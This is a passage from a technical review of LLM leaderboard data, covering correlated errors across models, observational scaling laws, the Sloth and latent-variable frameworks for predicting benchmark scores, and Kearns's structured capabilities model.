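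Models with the same parameter count can still differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data, and better data can raise many scores at once. The remaining correlation of 0.48 could come from these differences, from shared base models or from a common ability.

Controlling for size can also remove too much. If extra parameters improve a model's general reasoning, and better reasoning raises all its scores, then removing the effect of size would remove part of the common ability. Kearns's own model, covered in the next section, therefore lets size influence the abilities.

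Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, describes how developers of tests for people deal with this problem. They define the ability they want to measure, design questions that depend on it, and gather evidence against other explanations of the scores. Few benchmark developers define what they measure this clearly. The 0.96 correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro shows that they rank these models in nearly the same order, but not that they test the same ability. A model trained specifically for one could do much better on it than on the other.

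### Comparing the models' answers

Two models with equal scores can get different questions right, as the example in the first section showed. Even models that miss the same questions may choose different wrong answers. A response matrix of 1s and 0s leaves out those choices, but the details data include them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used these records to compare 349 of the 2,041 models then in the dataset. They began with the 500 most accurate models, so the sample has few weak ones. Of the 451 with usable data, they kept every model from the major developers and at most five from each individual who fine-tuned other models, so no single user dominates the sample.

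Averaged across all pairs of models, when both models got one of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time. If models picked wrong options at random, the rate would be 12.7%, slightly above the one in nine expected for a ten-option question because some questions have fewer options. Every pair agreed more often than the random rate.

The random baseline is probably too low, since some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two models with nothing in common could still choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Errors in the answer key could also increase agreement on answers marked wrong, because good models would choose the same correct answer even when the key marks it as wrong.

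Differences between pairs are easier to interpret, since all the models answered the same questions. Kim and colleagues used a regression to find what predicts agreement:

- Models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, with the other factors held constant.
- Models with the same architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. The regression has no separate variable for a shared base model, so some of this effect may come from fine-tunes of the same base.
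- Models of similar size agreed more often than models of very different sizes.
- Two models that were both one standard deviation above the average accuracy agreed about 5 points more often than two average models. If one was above the average and the other below it by the same amount, they agreed about 2 points less often.

These factors and the other variables in the regression together explain 34% of the variation between pairs. The analysis treats the 60,726 pairs as separate observations. Each model appears in 348 of them, so the reported standard errors are probably too small.

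Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that stronger models make more similar mistakes. They used the details data for MMLU-Pro and BBH from 130 models released by their original developers. Their measure takes into account the probability that each model gives to every answer option:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

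Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are equally accurate. Adjusting for it matters because accurate models often agree by both being right.

Suppose every question has ten options and each model gives the right answer an average probability of 50%. Unrelated models would agree on the right answer 25% of the time and on a wrong answer 2.8% of the time (0.25 / 9), for a total of 27.8%. If the observed agreement is 45%, the similarity is (0.45 − 0.278) / (1 − 0.278), or 0.24. A value of 0 means the models agree only as often as unrelated ones would.

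Goel and colleagues split the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity still rose with accuracy. Models fine-tuned from the same base therefore cannot fully explain the trend, though different developers may still use much of the same training text. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend either.

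These results also matter for interpreting correlations between benchmarks. Excluding fine-tunes and merges from a score matrix removes the most closely related models, but the remaining models still share many errors. Standard significance tests will therefore overstate how precisely the matrix measures the overlap.

Shared errors also cause problems when developers use one model to grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues tested this by using the most accurate model of an architecture as the judge and counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. This tended to inflate the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those with the same architecture, because a wrong answer counted as correct if both models gave it.

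## Predicting performance from public scores

A developer who plans a larger model would like to know how well it will do before paying to train it. The usual tool is a scaling law, a formula that relates performance to the amount of computation in training. Scaling laws work best within a single model family, a set of models of different sizes that share a training recipe, such as Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B. In its simplest form, the law is a straight line on logarithmic scales:

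log(error) = a + b × log(C)

- C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. Llama 2 7B has 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²² operations.
- a and b are constants for the family. b is negative because error falls as compute rises.

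Developers usually release only three to five models per family, too few to fit a reliable trend line, and training more for this purpose is expensive. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used existing public models from many families. Their observational scaling laws predict a model's score on a new task from its scores on standard benchmarks.

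### From standard benchmarks to a new task

The method has three steps:

1. Make a score matrix from the standard benchmarks and calculate its first three principal components. A model's values on these components, S, are its capability measures.
2. Within each family, fit a straight line from compute to each capability, S = a + b × log(C). Again, a and b differ between families.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve from the capabilities to the models' scores on the new task:

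Y = (1 − h) + h / (1 + exp(−x)), where x = w·S + v

Y is the score on the new task, from 0 to 1. The list w has one weight per capability, v is a constant, and x is the resulting combined capability for this task. The number h lies between 0.8 and 1 and sets the lowest possible score, 1 − h. In most experiments h was 1, so the lowest possible score was 0.

On this standard curve, combined capabilities of −6, −4, −2, 0 and 2 give scores of 0.2%, 1.8%, 12%, 50% and 88%. If combined capability rises by 2 with each larger model in a family, the score hardly moves at first and later gains 38 points in one step, so steady growth in capability can look like a jump in the score.

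Predictions need only steps 1 and 3. Step 2 links the capabilities to ordinary scaling laws and lets researchers express them as the compute a reference model family would need to match them. The method can therefore include models with undisclosed training compute, such as Mistral 7B and GPT-4.

Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models (models not further trained to follow instructions) from 21 families. They took most scores on the six v1 benchmarks from the Leaderboard as of May 2024 and ran the Evaluation Harness to fill gaps. They also ran XWinograd, a multilingual test, and added scores from HumanEval, a programming test with its own public leaderboard. They had to search papers for the number of training tokens. The first principal component of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. Within families, a linear function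 of log compute explained over 90% of the variation in the first component.

One of the published formulas predicts GSM8K scores when the prompt gets the model to write out its reasoning. It uses the other seven benchmarks, and the three components reduce to one weight for each:

| Benchmark | Weight | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5.03 | 0.438 | 0.698 | 0.579 |
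| ARC | 2.04 | 0.531 | 0.673 | 0.610 |
| HellaSwag | −0.10 | 0.777 | 0.873 | 0.749 |
| WinoGrande | 0.96 | 0.740 | 0.837 | 0.735 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.75 | 0.390 | 0.449 | 0.442 |
| XWinograd | −2.39 | 0.755 | 0.825 | 0.527 |
| HumanEval | 2.58 | 0.128 | 0.299 | 0.494 |
| x, after subtracting 4.77 | | −1.64 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Predicted GSM8K score | | 16% | 60% | 69% |

Phi-2 is a 2.7-billion-parameter model from a family trained on synthetic text. The Llama 2 family would need about 1.3 × 10²⁴ training operations to match its combined capability, or 56 times the compute used to train Phi-2. Ruan and colleagues suggest that Phi models look so efficient because this count leaves out the compute used to generate their training text. Training on test-like material would produce the same pattern, and the method cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

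The weights can also mislead for a model with an unusual mix of strengths, because they reflect how the benchmarks vary together across these particular models. XWinograd has a negative weight, so Phi-2's poor multilingual score raises its prediction, even though being worse at other languages does not make a model better at arithmetic. With Llama 2 70B's XWinograd score, Phi-2's prediction would be 52% instead of 69%.

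### Tests on stronger and later models

For most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. They began with "emergent" tasks, on which small models do little better than chance and larger ones seem to improve suddenly. The four main examples were three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The capability measures predicted the stronger models' scores well on all four, much better than training compute did. On the two arithmetic tasks, the usual cutoff left too many near-perfect models in the fit, so the researchers lowered it to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K from the standard benchmarks.

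The method did less well on another task, transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, where the curve predicted the rise but not its exact shape. The standard benchmarks may not cover the skill this task requires. Predictions are also less certain when few models in the fit score above chance, as with the Persian questions, because the steepness of the curve is then hard to estimate.

Ruan and colleagues tested predictions for agent tasks, which require a model to take a series of actions, using instruction-tuned models and scores from AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the top 10% of models on each benchmark: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate even though the held-out models did far better than those used in the fit. However, the test was small, and the predictions were somewhat too low when they held out 20% of the AgentBench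 models. The closed models' standard benchmark scores also came mostly from their developers, so they were not all measured with the same set-up, as the Leaderboard scores were.

The strongest evidence comes from predictions made in advance. The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The formulas for the four emergent tasks remained accurate. Those for GSM8K were reasonably accurate, though slightly less so for prompts that did not ask for reasoning. In the tests of shortened benchmarks, by contrast, regressions on individual items had failed badly on stronger models. A curve with three capabilities probably does better partly because it has far fewer weights to estimate.

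Ruan and colleagues also fitted new curves for three v2 benchmarks, GPQA, MATH and BBH, and these again predicted larger models' scores more accurately than predictions based on compute. They left out the other half of v2, excluding IFEval and MuSR because existing models still scored near the floor, and MMLU-Pro because it was too easy to predict.

To apply the method to a new benchmark, researchers have to run the benchmark on enough public models to fit the curve. In the GSM8K tests, a selected set of 12 models gave nearly the same curves as all 47. The set was made up of whole families that together cover the range of capabilities, such as Llama 2, Llama 3, DeepSeek-Coder and Falcon. Random selections did much worse, even with 20 models.

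### Predicting models that do not exist yet

An observational scaling law needs the target's scores on the standard benchmarks, so someone must already have trained it. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, removed this requirement by predicting the latent abilities themselves from a model's size and training data:

θ = a + b₁ log(s) + b₂ log(t) + b₃ log(s) log(t)

Here θ is one latent ability, s is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. The slopes b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the same for all families, while each family has its own a, which stands for how efficiently it turns resources into ability. A second formula turns the abilities into a benchmark score:

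score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(u·θ + d)))

The constant g is the score from guessing, u measures how much the benchmark depends on each ability, and d sets its difficulty. Because model families share the same slopes, one small model is enough to estimate the value of a for its family. If the small model does better than expected for its size and data, Sloth assumes that larger models in the family will too.

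Maia Polo and colleagues extended Ruan's data with more models from both editions of the Leaderboard, bringing the total to 30 families. Of these, 28 have v1 scores, 17 have v2 scores, and 15 have both. In the main test, the researchers gave Sloth scores for only the smallest model in a family and used it to predict the rest. Its errors were often lower than those of rules based on compute alone, and similar to or lower than those of a version that treated each benchmark separately. To keep closely related models out of the fit, the researchers removed a family's base models when testing its instruction-tuned versions, and vice versa.

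The most flexible version of Sloth learns the shape of the curve with a small neural network. The researchers warn that it is not guaranteed to work on models very unlike those used to fit it. It usually still needs at least one model from the new family.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, keep the same two formulas but add a measure of uncertainty. They treat the family values as draws from a normal distribution and let scores vary randomly around the curve. They then calculate a 95% prediction interval for each score, which reflects uncertainty about the family, the slopes and the benchmark.

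The data cover 285 models in 170 families, from both editions. When Cai and colleagues withheld larger models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, nearly all the true scores fell inside the intervals. The intervals for GPQA and MuSR were wide because scores on these benchmarks do not rise consistently with model size. Most of the width came from random variation in scores, so adding families would not narrow the intervals much.

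The number of families is large partly because the researchers count fine-tuned models separately from their base models. Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct, for example, are two families, because fine-tuning has unpredictable effects. The statistical model assumes that families are independent, but two families with the same base share most of their training, so the standard errors are probably too small. For the prediction tests, the researchers did remove same-size relatives of each target from the fit.

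Missing scores are another weakness. Only 98 of the 285 models appear in both editions, and the method assumes that, among models of equal ability, whether a score is missing doesn't depend on how high it would have been. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that if this assumption is wrong, the overlap between editions may not remove all the bias.

The two studies also differ on what drives mathematical ability. In Sloth, GSM8K and MATH scores depend mainly on a "reasoning" ability that rises with model size and only slightly with training tokens. Cai's model has a separate ability tied to MATH, with a slope of 0.77 for training tokens and 0.43 for model size. Both studies use the same inputs and much of the same data, so the difference probably comes from how they define abilities. The names of these latent abilities are researchers' interpretations, and Sloth's "instruction following" ability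 disappears when the model has four abilities instead of three.

This matters for both studies' advice on how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. For 1.6 × 10²² operations, Cai and colleagues recommend 0.18 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, but 17.8 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens for common sense. Both token counts are at a limit of the range they allowed for training data. The formula makes such results likely because, when b₃ is close to zero, the best choice is to put as much compute as the limits allow into whichever of size or data has the steeper slope. The limits apply to size and data separately, so the recommended combination may not resemble any model in the dataset.

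### Separating size from ability

Sloth and Cai's framework need training token counts, which are hard to find for thousands of community models. Kearns used only the parameter count, which the v2 table records, and could therefore include almost every model in v2. The resulting "structured capabilities model" combines factor analysis with a scaling law. It has two parts:

ability = k × log(n) + remainder

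transformed score = weighted sum of abilities + error

Here n is the number of parameters and k is the effect of size on that ability. The remainder allows two models of the same size to differ in ability, and the error term covers quirks of a single test, such as its answer format. Principal component analysis has no such error term, so these quirks can end up in the capability measures. The transformation log((score − chance) / (1 − score)) turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. It is undefined for scores at or below chance, so anyone using the method has to decide how to treat them.

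Kearns fitted the model, with five abilities, to 19 BBH subtasks and compared it with an ordinary factor model on the same transformed scores. Including size improved the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). The ordinary factor model did slightly better on measures based only on how closely a model reproduces the correlations between subtasks. The improvement in the criterion shows that size helps to predict the scores. Because the ordinary factor model did not include size, the comparison cannot show that a general factor only reflects size.

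Kearns draws that stronger conclusion from another comparison. In an ordinary factor model of the raw scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. An ordinary factor model of the transformed scores used no information about size but gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size changed little.

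To compare the structured model with observational scaling laws, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated abilities from the other 18. A regression fitted to the bottom 80% of scores on the missing subtask then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. Knowing a model's other scores clearly helps, but the difference between the structured model and principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The structured model did better on 12 of 19 subtasks, but two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. One subtask, about when a person could have done something, accounts for about 70% of the difference in error. Without it, the errors are 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components.

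This test is also easier than predicting a new task. All 19 subtasks are multiple-choice and come from BBH, and fine-tunes of the same base model can fall on both sides of the 80% line. Ruan's tests mostly avoided this overlap by using base models, though a few of these, such as CodeLlama, are further-trained versions of others. Repeating Kearns's comparison with whole base-model groups held out and a benchmark other than BBH as the target would show whether the structured model's small advantage is real.
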